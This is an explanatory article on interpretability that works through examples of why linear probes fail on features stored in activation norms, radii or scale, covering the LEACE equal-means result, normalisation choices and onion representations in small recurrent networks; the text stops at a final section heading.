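# What linear probes miss when a feature is stored in the magnitude of activations

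## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean to store a feature in magnitude?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on the hidden activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations carry some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb or the position of an object. Researchers call such a property a feature, though the word has no settled definition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. A linear probe finds a feature only if the feature shifts activations along some fixed direction. A network can also store a feature in a quantity with no fixed direction, such as the length of an activation or its distance from a centre, and a linear probe can then miss it.

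### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). The vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number. That space has thousands of dimensions in a large model, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Dividing a vector by its norm gives its direction, a vector of norm 1 that points the same way. The direction of (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation x onto a direction w is the dot product w·x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It is negative when x points away from w.

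A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, with the weights w and the constant b learned from labelled examples. The probe reads the direction in which w points, and w need not have norm 1. For a yes-or-no feature, the usual choice is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and finds the w and b that make the true labels most probable. For a quantity, the score is the prediction, and training minimises the squared error. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) fits object positions this way. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error to discourage large weights, which can fit noise when activations have many dimensions.

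Suppose a layer gives the activations (4, 1) and (1, 4) for two past-tense verbs, and (2, −1) and (−1, 2) for two present-tense verbs. Neither axis alone separates the tenses, because on each axis one present-tense verb has the value 2, which lies between the past-tense values of 1 and 4. A probe with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2.1 does separate them. The projections onto w are 3.8 and 3.2 for the past tense and 1.0 and 0.4 for the present. Adding b gives scores of 1.7, 1.1, −1.1 and −1.7, so the probabilities of "past" are about 0.85, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.15.

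Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations, without letting this training change the network. Training such a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, they trained probes to predict the image's class. The probes' error rate fell almost without interruption, from 99% on the raw input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

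That fall occurs because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. A layer cannot add information about the image that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can use only the picture. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier in particular.

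Researchers have often concluded too much from a failed probe. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes early papers in which researchers took low accuracy to mean that the network did not represent the property, or did not represent it usefully. For a linear probe, that inference holds only if networks store features in a linearly readable form. A more powerful probe might detect features stored in other forms, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed through its own power and reveal little about the representation.

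### Scores and interventions

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe puts on the right side of its threshold. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. In the tense example both equal 1. If b changes from −2.1 to −3.5, the verb at (1, 4) falls on the wrong side and accuracy drops to 75%, but AUC stays at 1 because both past-tense verbs still score higher than both present-tense ones. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when a feature is rare. If one token in a hundred has the feature, a probe that gives every token the same score, below the threshold, is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

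Neither number shows whether the network uses the feature. Researchers train the probe after the network, and the probe's score describes only the activations. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the model's task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probing as a way to generate hypotheses, which other methods must confirm.

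An intervention is one such method. The experimenter changes an activation while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the formula for a common version, which deletes a direction w from an activation h:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Removing the component along w = (0.8, 0.6) from the verb's activation at (4, 1) gives (0.96, −1.28), whose projection onto w is zero. If the model relied on that direction for tense, it should now do worse at tasks that need tense. A more demanding test is to edit the activation to change the tense it encodes to present, then check whether the model continues in the present tense.

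*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that an intervention may leave some of the target property behind or damage other properties that correlate with it. Features stored in magnitude pose a further difficulty, because deleting a direction assumes that the feature lies along one. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) observe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that typical causal studies intervene only on linear representations. Testing a feature that depends on length or scale requires changing the length or scale.

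### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers expect linear probes to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store features as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished the weak hypothesis that some or many of the features a network uses are directions from the strong hypothesis that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many features with probes is little evidence for the strong hypothesis, because a search with linear tools finds linear features whatever else the network contains. If some features are not directions,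 a plan to list all of a model's features and check each one for safety makes much less sense.

The hedge "or the vast majority" also matters, because a single non-linear feature would refute the claim that all features in all networks are linear, but not the claim that most are. Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strict reading, under which a mechanistic analysis needs only linear encodings.

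"Linear" needs defining too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah wrote that earlier statements of the hypothesis had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the mathematical claim much the more important, and it has two parts:

- *Composition as addition.* When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
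- *Intensity as scaling.* Making a feature stronger or weaker stretches or shrinks its vector without changing what the vector means.

On this account, a feature's intensity is how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. A feature can also have more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Each day is then a ray starting at zero, and distance along the ray is the intensity.

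Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he was not confident that it belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat it as a separate hypothesis, which they call linear accessibility. They use linear representation to mean that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where each z is a feature's value and each a is its vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector b whose dot product with the activation equals z to within a small error.

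A feature's own vector and its probe vector can differ. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A text with cat at 2 and happy at 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy" and returns exactly 2 for cat, while (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to "cat" and returns 1 for happy. A probe vector must be perpendicular, or nearly so, to the vectors of the *other* features, which becomes harder as features crowd into fewer dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that, if up to k features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² for linear reading, but only roughly with k if non-linear methods are allowed. Crowding alone can therefore make a linear probe fail even when every feature is stored as a direction, which is a separate problem from failures caused by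 magnitude.

### Four senses of magnitude

Researchers use "magnitude" for at least four quantities, and one of them is harmless.

**Intensity along a feature's own direction.** Suppose positive sentiment lies along (0.6, 0.8), with mild approval at (0.6, 0.8) and enthusiasm at (3, 4). Their projections onto that direction are 1 and 5, and a ridge probe can output these values directly. This is storage in magnitude in the everyday sense, but it is linear, and it is what Olah means by intensity as scaling. The size of a feature's activation is not always the amount of the property in the input, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions. Linear probes have difficulty with the three remaining quantities, and "magnitude-coded feature" refers only to features stored in those.

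A network can store a feature in the absolute value of a coordinate, or in the radius within a subspace. Suppose a feature is on at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and off at (0, 1), so that it depends on the distance from zero along the first axis. The "off" point is halfway between the two "on" points, so any linear score gives it the average of their scores, and no threshold can put it on one side and both "on" points on the other. A threshold on the absolute value of the first coordinate does separate them.

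With two axes instead of one, the absolute value becomes a radius. Suppose two axes of a larger activation represent the days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, and the circle's radius shows how strongly the text evokes any day, with 3 for a text about a weekly timetable and 1 for a passing mention. A linear probe can pick out Tuesday, because Tuesday has its own direction. It cannot recover the radius, because any weight that raises its score on one side of the circle lowers it equally on the opposite side, so its average score over the seven days is the same at radius 3 as at radius 1. This arrangement satisfies both parts of Olah's definition but fails his tentative third condition, so whether to call it linear is partly a matter of definition, though the probe fails either way. Similar cases already arise in practice. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* notes that structural probes,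 which recover a sentence's grammatical tree from distances between its word vectors, need a quadratic geometry.

**The norm of the whole vector.** Here a feature is on when the activation is long, whatever its direction. For example, it is on at (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which have norm 5, and off at (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1. The "off" point again lies on the line between the two "on" points, so no linear probe can separate on from off. Most language models have normalisation layers, which rescale each activation to a standard size before the next computation. This rescaling removes a feature stored in the whole norm but can preserve one stored in a radius within a subspace. Rescaled to norm 1, (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) become the same vector. The earlier points (3, 1) and (0, 1) become roughly (0.95, 0.32) and (0, 1), so the absolute value on the first axis still distinguishes them.

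A researcher can check for this kind of storage by training one probe on the raw activations, one on activations rescaled to unit length, and one on the norm alone. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) did this for a set of concepts in several language models. The unit-length probes nearly matched the raw ones, and the norm-only probes performed near chance. This suggests that direction carries those concepts, though the norm might still hold other information.

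**Scale as an address.** A network that has to remember a sequence can store every item with the same few vectors and use the size of each vector to mark the item's place. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because a reader has to peel off the largest item before the next one shows. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the network add the first token at full size and the second at one tenth:

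| Sequence | Activation | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A |

A linear probe can read the first token by checking which coordinate is larger. It can't reliably read the second token, because all four activations lie on one straight line. Along that line the second token runs B, A, B, A, so no single cut separates the As from the Bs. A decoder that first identifies the first token and subtracts its vector is left with (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), which a linear probe can tell apart without error. The network composes its items by addition, as Olah's definition requires, but it breaks the rule about scaling, because shrinking A's vector to a tenth changes its meaning from "A came first" to "A came second".

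## When does a linear probe fail on a magnitude-coded feature, and when does it still work?

A linear probe fails on a binary feature when activations with the feature have the same average as those without it, however else the two groups differ. This happens with a magnitude-coded feature when activations are spread evenly around the point from which magnitude is measured. If they all lie on one side of that point, an ordinary linear probe can sometimes recover a radius or a norm almost perfectly.

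### The equal-means condition

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the exact condition under which probes trained with a convex loss fail. If every class has the same mean activation, no linear probe achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant probe, which has w = 0 and so gives every activation the same score. A loss is the penalty for a score, given the true label. It is convex if the average penalty for two scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. Log loss, which logistic regression minimises, and squared error are both convex.

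The proof is short. Take any linear probe w·x + b.

1. By convexity, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if every activation in the class received the class's average score.
2. Because the probe is linear, that average score is w·μ + b, where μ is the class's mean activation.
3. If the classes share a mean, they share an average score. The probe's loss is then at least the loss of a constant probe that outputs this one score.

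The converse holds for log loss. With two classes, the best constant probe outputs p, the share of positive examples. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the positive and negative classes. If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, so a small step in w towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss and the constant was not the best probe after all. A constant is therefore optimal exactly when the means are equal. An equivalent condition is that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

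Belrose and colleagues call such activations "linearly guarded". They adapted the term from a definition by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, who asked in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) when a given family of classifiers cannot recover a concept.

The theorem also shows that making the class means equal hides a feature from linear probes. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. It rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the component that correlates with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues applied it to gender in BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

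LEACE does nothing to a feature stored as distance from a shared centre if the class means are already equal. A linear probe will then fail to detect the feature, although all of it is still there.

### Two shells

Suppose activations lie at distance 1 from zero when a feature is off and at distance 2 when it is on, with the two classes equally common and spread evenly over all directions. Each class is a pair of points on a line, a circle in a plane, or a spherical shell in higher dimensions. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used a dataset of this kind with radii 1 and 1.3. Drawing each entry of a vector from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector to the chosen radius generates an example.

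Both classes have mean zero, so the theorem applies. Their symmetry also fixes the AUC. In any direction, a projection of t is as likely as one of −t, so a random "on" example outranks a random "off" example exactly half the time. Accuracy behaves differently, because a threshold can exploit the greater reach of the outer shell:

| Dimensions | AUC in every direction | Best accuracy with one threshold |
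|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 64 | 0.5 | about 58% |

On the line, a threshold at 1.5 misclassifies only the outer point at −2. In the plane, the best threshold is at 1. No inner point lies beyond it, but a third of the outer circle does (the arc within 60° of w), so accuracy is 2/3. In 64 dimensions most projections onto w are small, typically about 0.125 for the inner shell and 0.25 for the outer. The best threshold is about 0.17, with roughly 25% of the outer shell and 8.5% of the inner shell beyond it, so accuracy is about 58%. Adding more dimensions barely changes the accuracy, which approaches 58.1%. With the radii in *Adversarial Spheres*, the corresponding limit is about 53%.

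A researcher who chooses the threshold to maximise accuracy could therefore report a weak linear signal where no direction ranks the classes better than chance. Training with log loss would not find even that rule, because no choice of slope and constant brings the average loss for the four points on the line below 0.69, the loss of a constant probability of one half. The rule corresponds to a probe with the score x − 1.5, which has an average log loss of 1.14. Most of this comes from the point at −2, which gets a confidently wrong score and a loss of 3.53, whereas accuracy counts it as only one error among four.

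The squared distance from zero is 1 for every inner point and 4 for every outer point, so a quadratic probe can compute it and separate the classes perfectly with a threshold at 2.5, in any number of dimensions. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to polynomial probes. If the average of every product of up to N entries is the same across classes, no polynomial of degree N achieves a lower convex loss than a constant. The two shells meet this condition for N = 1 but not for N = 2, because the average squared entry is four times as large on the outer shell.

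*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. Suppose one class has a quarter of its points at 3 and the rest at −1, while the other class has all its points at 0. Both means are zero, but scoring by −x ranks the first class above the second three times out of four, for an AUC of 0.75. A probe fully fitted under log loss, the standard training objective, doesn't find this score and instead gives every point the same value, for an AUC of 0.5.

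The guarantee also covers only the data the probe was fitted on. In a finite sample, the class means differ slightly by chance, and a probe will fit this difference. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a radius is linearly readable, and the probe needs testing on new examples.

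### Predicting the radius itself

A researcher might instead train a probe to predict the distance r as a number. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, which is 0 for a probe that always outputs the average. Belrose and colleagues note that their result also holds for numerical targets under squared error when the activation and target have zero covariance.

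Symmetry about the centre is enough to meet it. For every activation at c + v, where c is the centre, an activation at c − v is equally likely and has the same radius. Their contributions to the covariance, v·r and −v·r, cancel. The least-squares weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, r)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. With zero covariance the weights are zero, the probe always predicts the average radius, and R² is 0.

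Real activations will rarely be perfectly symmetric, but a modest imbalance helps the probe very little. In the earlier example with points at ±1 and ±2, if both radii stay equally common, R² is 0 when half the points are positive, 0.03 when 75% are, and 0.30 when 95% are. It reaches 1 only when every point is positive, because the radius then equals the coordinate.

### When activations lie to one side

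That last case has a high-dimensional counterpart. Suppose each activation has the form

x = r(m + ε)

where m is a fixed vector of norm 1, ε is random noise with mean zero, and r is the magnitude that stores the feature. The activations form a cone around m with its tip at zero. Projecting x onto m gives r(1 + m·ε), which is r with a proportional error. Only the noise along m matters, however much there is in other directions.

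For example, suppose the space has 64 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, and r is 1 for "off" and 2 for "on". The total noise has a norm of about 0.8, nearly as long as m. But the projections onto m are 1 ± 0.1 for "off" and 2 ± 0.2 for "on", so a threshold at 4/3 classifies more than 99.9% of examples correctly. This case differs from the shells because it doesn't meet the equal-means condition. The class means are m and 2m, so a change in length is also a shift along a fixed direction.

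A linear probe can also detect magnitude when activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The negative of a non-zero activation vector then never appears in the data, so the activations cannot be symmetric about zero. A probe with equal weights computes the sum of the entries, which here equals the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm). When many entries contribute, this sum also tracks the Euclidean norm. For example, if we draw 64 independent values from a standard normal distribution, set the negative ones to zero and multiply the vector by r, the sum is about 25.5 ± 4.7 for r = 1 and 51 ± 9.3 for r = 2. The sum therefore separates the two cases with an AUC of about 0.99. Its relative spread shrinks as the number of entries grows.

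Researchers have often found cones in language models. They usually measure them with cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two activations after each is scaled to norm 1. The average over random pairs equals the squared length of the average unit vector, and is zero if directions are spread evenly. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. The 64-dimensional example above has an average of about 0.61, so a cone doesn't have to be very narrow for a probe to read the magnitude. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average of about 0.99 for BERT representations averaged over a text, and 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that processes text through a recurrent state instead of attention.

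However, models differ. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) found a strong shared offset in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but a much weaker one in Llama-2. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the residual stream, the running activation that each layer adds to, across several architectures. One direction dominated the variance in the transformers Pythia and Falcon, while Mamba's variance was spread far more evenly. This need not conflict with the 0.9999 figure, which describes Mamba's internal states rather than its residual stream. Variance also measures spread around the mean, while the cone argument depends on where the mean is. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) warns that some conclusions in this literature depend on fragile measures.

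A linear probe can fail to read magnitude even when the activations lie in a very narrow cone. In the formula above, the offset rm grows with r. Suppose instead that the offset is fixed, with "off" activations on a circle of radius 1 around (10, 0) and "on" activations on a circle of radius 2 around the same point. Every activation lies within 12° of the first axis, so the average cosine similarity is close to 1. But both classes have the mean (10, 0), so the linear probe fails as it did around zero. Jorgensen and colleagues model activations with a fixed offset, as αf + b + v, where f is the vector for a behaviour, b is the same for every activation and v is noise. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish a fixed offset from one that grows with the feature. The direct check is to compare the class means or compute the covariance between activation and radius.

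A linear probe can also read a magnitude when the dataset is narrow. On the line, if the data contain only positive points, a probe separates 1 from 2 without error. In many dimensions, keeping only the half of each shell on one side of a plane through zero raises the best AUC to about 0.7. A probe trained on texts about a single topic could therefore succeed on those texts and then fail on texts about many topics.

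He and colleagues found a related effect in image models. They used LEACE to equalise the overall means for one attribute, then looked within groups of images that shared a second attribute. Across 85 pairs of attributes in a dataset of celebrity faces, information about the erased attribute persisted within those groups in all four models they tested. The result shows that means that are equal over a whole dataset can still differ within parts of it, though the study did not examine magnitude.

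### Centring, standardising and scaling to unit length

Researchers often transform activations before training a probe. Three common transformations have quite different effects on a feature stored in magnitude.

Centring subtracts the average activation μ from every example. This doesn't change what a linear probe can learn, because w·(x − μ) + b equals w·x + (b − w·μ), and training can absorb the shift into the constant. But it can greatly change how well the norm separates the classes. For the circles around (10, 0), raw norms run from 9 to 11 in one class and from 8 to 12 in the other, so they overlap. After centring, the norms are exactly 1 and 2, so a threshold on the norm separates the classes, though a linear probe still can't.

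**Standardising** also divides each entry by its standard deviation σ, which again leaves the set of possible linear scores unchanged. *Refit the Probe* converts the standardised probe's weights for use on raw activations by dividing each weight by the σ of its entry. The converted weights produce the same scores up to a constant. If the weights aren't converted before an intervention, the intervention deletes the wrong direction.

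Standardising matters when the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights. An entry with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight of 100 to move the score by 1 per standard deviation, and a ridge penalty discourages such a large weight. After standardising, a weight of 1 is enough. A penalised probe may therefore miss a readable magnitude in the raw data but find it in the standardised data.

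Standardising can also distort distances, which matters for any probe that uses the norm. If two entries have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the deviations (3, 0) and (0, 3) from the mean become (1, 0) and (0, 3), so two points that were both at radius 3 are now at radii 1 and 3. For the evenly spread shells, every entry has the same standard deviation, so standardising scales both radii by the same factor and a norm threshold still works.

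**Scaling to unit length** divides each activation by its own norm, and unlike the other two operations it cannot be undone. Two shells around zero land on the same unit sphere, where no probe of any kind can tell them apart. The cone loses its signal as well, because r cancels:

r(m + ε) / ‖r(m + ε)‖ = (m + ε) / ‖m + ε‖

The order of centring and scaling can change this result. In the 64-dimensional cone, the average activation is 1.5m, so centring first moves the class means to −0.5m and 0.5m, on opposite sides of zero. Scaling to unit length then preserves much of that contrast, with projections onto m of about −0.53 for one class and 0.30 for the other, and a spread of about 0.1 in each. Scaling first removes r, and centring can't restore it. A report that activations were "centred and normalised" therefore needs to give the order.

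For the comparison of raw, unit-length and norm-only probes, the simplest arrangements predict these results:

| Storage | Raw activations | Unit-length activations | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | High | High | Chance |
| Two shells around zero | Chance | Chance | High |
| Cone that stretches with the feature | High | Chance | High |

The probe results in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* match the first row, even for a model whose activation norms vary widely. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the standard deviation of the norm was about 53% of its mean, compared with 8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yet on the sentiment of film-review sentences, a probe using only the norm of Gemma's activations scored 48.8%, while one using the activations scaled to unit length scored 71.0%.

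The comparison is much less informative when the feature is a radius within a small subspace, because changes in that radius might affect the total norm too little for a norm-only probe to detect.

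## Do trained networks ever store information by scale alone?

Small recurrent networks can come close to storing information by scale alone. Csordás and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to repeat short sequences, and the smallest appear to have stored every position in the same directions at different scales. In the largest, each position had its own directions, which a linear probe could read. A later study of another recurrent network found that a stored item's direction rotated with its position while its scale shrank, so scale carried only part of the information.

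### The repeat task and the update gate

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it remembers in a single activation vector of fixed size, the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs) with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries. Each network read one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then a marker for the start of the repeat phase. It then had to output the same tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input.

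The tokens are random, so the network cannot guess later ones from earlier ones, and the hidden state at the end of the input has to contain the whole sequence. After training on a million sequences, the networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error at N = 48, 97% at N = 64, and nearly all at N = 128 and above.

At each step t, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old state, then blends the candidate with the old state:

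hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and z is the update gate, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The new value replaces the old one where z is near 1, and the old value stays where z is near 0.

For simplicity, suppose all gate entries are equal and u depends only on the current token. Let the gate be 1 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The first token's vector enters at full size, and the next two steps shrink it to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The second token ends at 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the third at 0.01. A gate that closes gradually therefore gives each position its own scale. A gate that stayed at 0.5 would produce scales of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, making the newest token the largest, but repeating a sequence from its start requires the first token to be the largest.

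Csordás and colleagues plotted the gates and found that all entries in the N = 64 network closed gradually and together. In the N = 1,024 network, individual entries closed sharply at different positions, which froze a different part of the state for each token.

### Reading one layer at a time

Take three tokens with one axis each, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and let the scales be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, C, A then gives the state (0.01, 1, 0.1). A reader recovers it in three steps:

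1. The second entry is the largest, so the first token is B. Subtracting B at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0, 0.1).
2. The third entry is now the largest, so the second token is C. Subtracting C at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0, 0).
3. Only the first entry remains, so the third token is A.

According to Csordás and colleagues, a small GRU does much the same. Its output layer picks out the dominant token, and the network then uses that token, fed back as input, to subtract the token's contribution from the hidden state before the next output.

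When a token repeats, the state contains the same vector twice, at different scales. The sequence B, B, A gives (0.01, 1.1, 0). The reader finds B and subtracts 1, which leaves (0.01, 0.1, 0), so B is the largest again. Subtracting 0.1 then leaves A as the largest. The reader has to subtract exactly the right amount, because deleting the whole component along B, as the standard intervention on a direction does, would remove both copies and make A the next token. With these scales, the decimal digits of each entry mark that token's positions, so 1.01 along B would mean that B came first and third.

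The scales need not fall tenfold from one position to the next. If each scale is γ times the one before, the first token is hardest to read when all the later positions hold the same rival token. Their scales then add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the first, which is below 1 whenever γ is below 0.5. Csordás and colleagues built a toy memory with γ fixed at 0.4 and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five trained copies repeated their test sequences perfectly.

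### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace, a set of directions that holds the token at that position and nothing else. They tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for parts of an activation that an experimenter can swap between two inputs with a predictable effect on the output. The test works as follows:

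1. Choose a target sequence, such as b d a c, and some of its positions, such as the first and third.
2. Make a "base" sequence by replacing the tokens at those positions with random ones, and a "source" sequence by replacing the tokens everywhere else. The base might be x d y c and the source b q a r.
3. Run both through the trained network and multiply each final hidden state by a rotation matrix R, so that each position's subspace lines up with its own group of coordinates.
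4. Copy the coordinates for the first and third positions from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network produce its output.
5. Count a success if the output is b d a c.

Training adjusts R and the assignment of coordinates to positions so that the swap succeeds as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In two dimensions, suppose the first position uses the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the second uses (−0.6, 0.8). A base state of (2, 1) has the rotated coordinates 2.2 and −0.4, and a source state of (0, 3) has 1.8 and 2.4. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives 1.8 and −0.4, which rotates back to (1.68, 0.76). This changes the first position without changing the second. No choice of R can separate the positions this way in an onion representation, because every position uses the same directions.

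The second hypothesis was that each subspace stores a bigram, a pair of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own outputs, because after producing d it could find the stored pair that starts with d and output the second token. Pairs alone are not enough when tokens repeat, since in a b a c the token a is followed by both b and c. The researchers also used DAS to test this hypothesis, swapping both pairs that contain the changed token.

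The onion hypothesis came third, after they had looked at the gates. To test it, they replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference of two token vectors:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

Training learns a vector e for each token and the four vectors g, γ, β and b, which set the scale at every position. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence, averaged over five training runs:

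| Intervention | N = 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per bigram | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled token difference | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At N = 64, swapping subspaces almost never works, but the scaled difference works 87% of the time. The networks with 512 or more entries have a separate subspace for each position, as the researchers first expected.

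The last row cannot establish an onion on its own, because the scaled difference also succeeds in the largest networks, where the first row shows separate subspaces. This is probably because sⱼ contains a different scale for every entry of the state. It can be large in some entries for the first position and in others for the fifth, which roughly imitates separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a mixture of decay rates can approximate gates that close one after another. A strict onion would multiply the whole token vector by one number per position, which this intervention does not require. The case for an onion at N = 64 therefore also depends on the failure of the subspace swaps and on the gates closing together.

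In a control, the researchers set γ and β to 1, which removes the exponential decay but leaves a scale that rises by 1 at each position. Accuracy at N = 64 fell to 21%. This shows that the learned schedule matters, but not how an intervention with the same scale at every position would perform.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether DAS had failed simply because small networks are hard for it. They trained networks that received blank inputs during the repeat phase instead of their own outputs. At N = 64, swapping bigram subspaces in these networks succeeded 95% of the time, while using the scaled difference succeeded only 41% of the time. DAS can therefore find subspaces in a 64-entry state when they exist.

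A more general worry is that interventions that go beyond linear subspaces may be too flexible to be informative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly mild assumptions that an experimenter free to choose any non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm, so a match would mean nothing. The scaled difference allows much less freedom. For N = 64 it has 2,176 learned numbers (30 token vectors and four scale vectors of 64 entries each), and the same numbers must work for every sequence.

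### What probes could read

Csordás and colleagues also trained five kinds of probe to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden state. The linear probe and the multilayer probe, a small network with a non-linear step, predicted all the tokens at once. Two others were new GRU decoders, only one of which received its own outputs back as input. The fifth, the onion probe, identified the dominant token with a small classifier, subtracted that token's vector at a learned scale, and repeated this on what was left.

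| Probe on N = 64 networks | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The multilayer probe failed even though it could compute distances, products and other non-linear functions. To succeed, it would have had to learn up to nine rounds of identification and subtraction in a single pass. The onion probe needs to learn only one round, which it then reuses. Its classifier also applies normalisation, so once the layers above a faint layer have been subtracted, the faint layer becomes as large as the first one was. Normalisation sped up training a great deal but wasn't strictly necessary.

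These scores evidently count whole sequences, since guessing one token out of 30 would be right about 3% of the time. They don't measure the linear probe's accuracy at each position. If its errors were independent, a probe that was right about 60% of the time on each token would get only 1% of nine-token sequences entirely right. The scores do show that the linear probe could not recover the whole sequence that the network went on to repeat.

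The linear probe improved as the networks grew, from 0.31 at N = 128 to 0.89 at N = 256 and 0.99 at N = 1,024, which agrees with the intervention results. A researcher who studied only the largest networks would have no reason to suspect that linear probes could fail on this task. Whether a dictionary of fixed directions could represent the small networks' states is a separate question.

### Why only the smallest networks?

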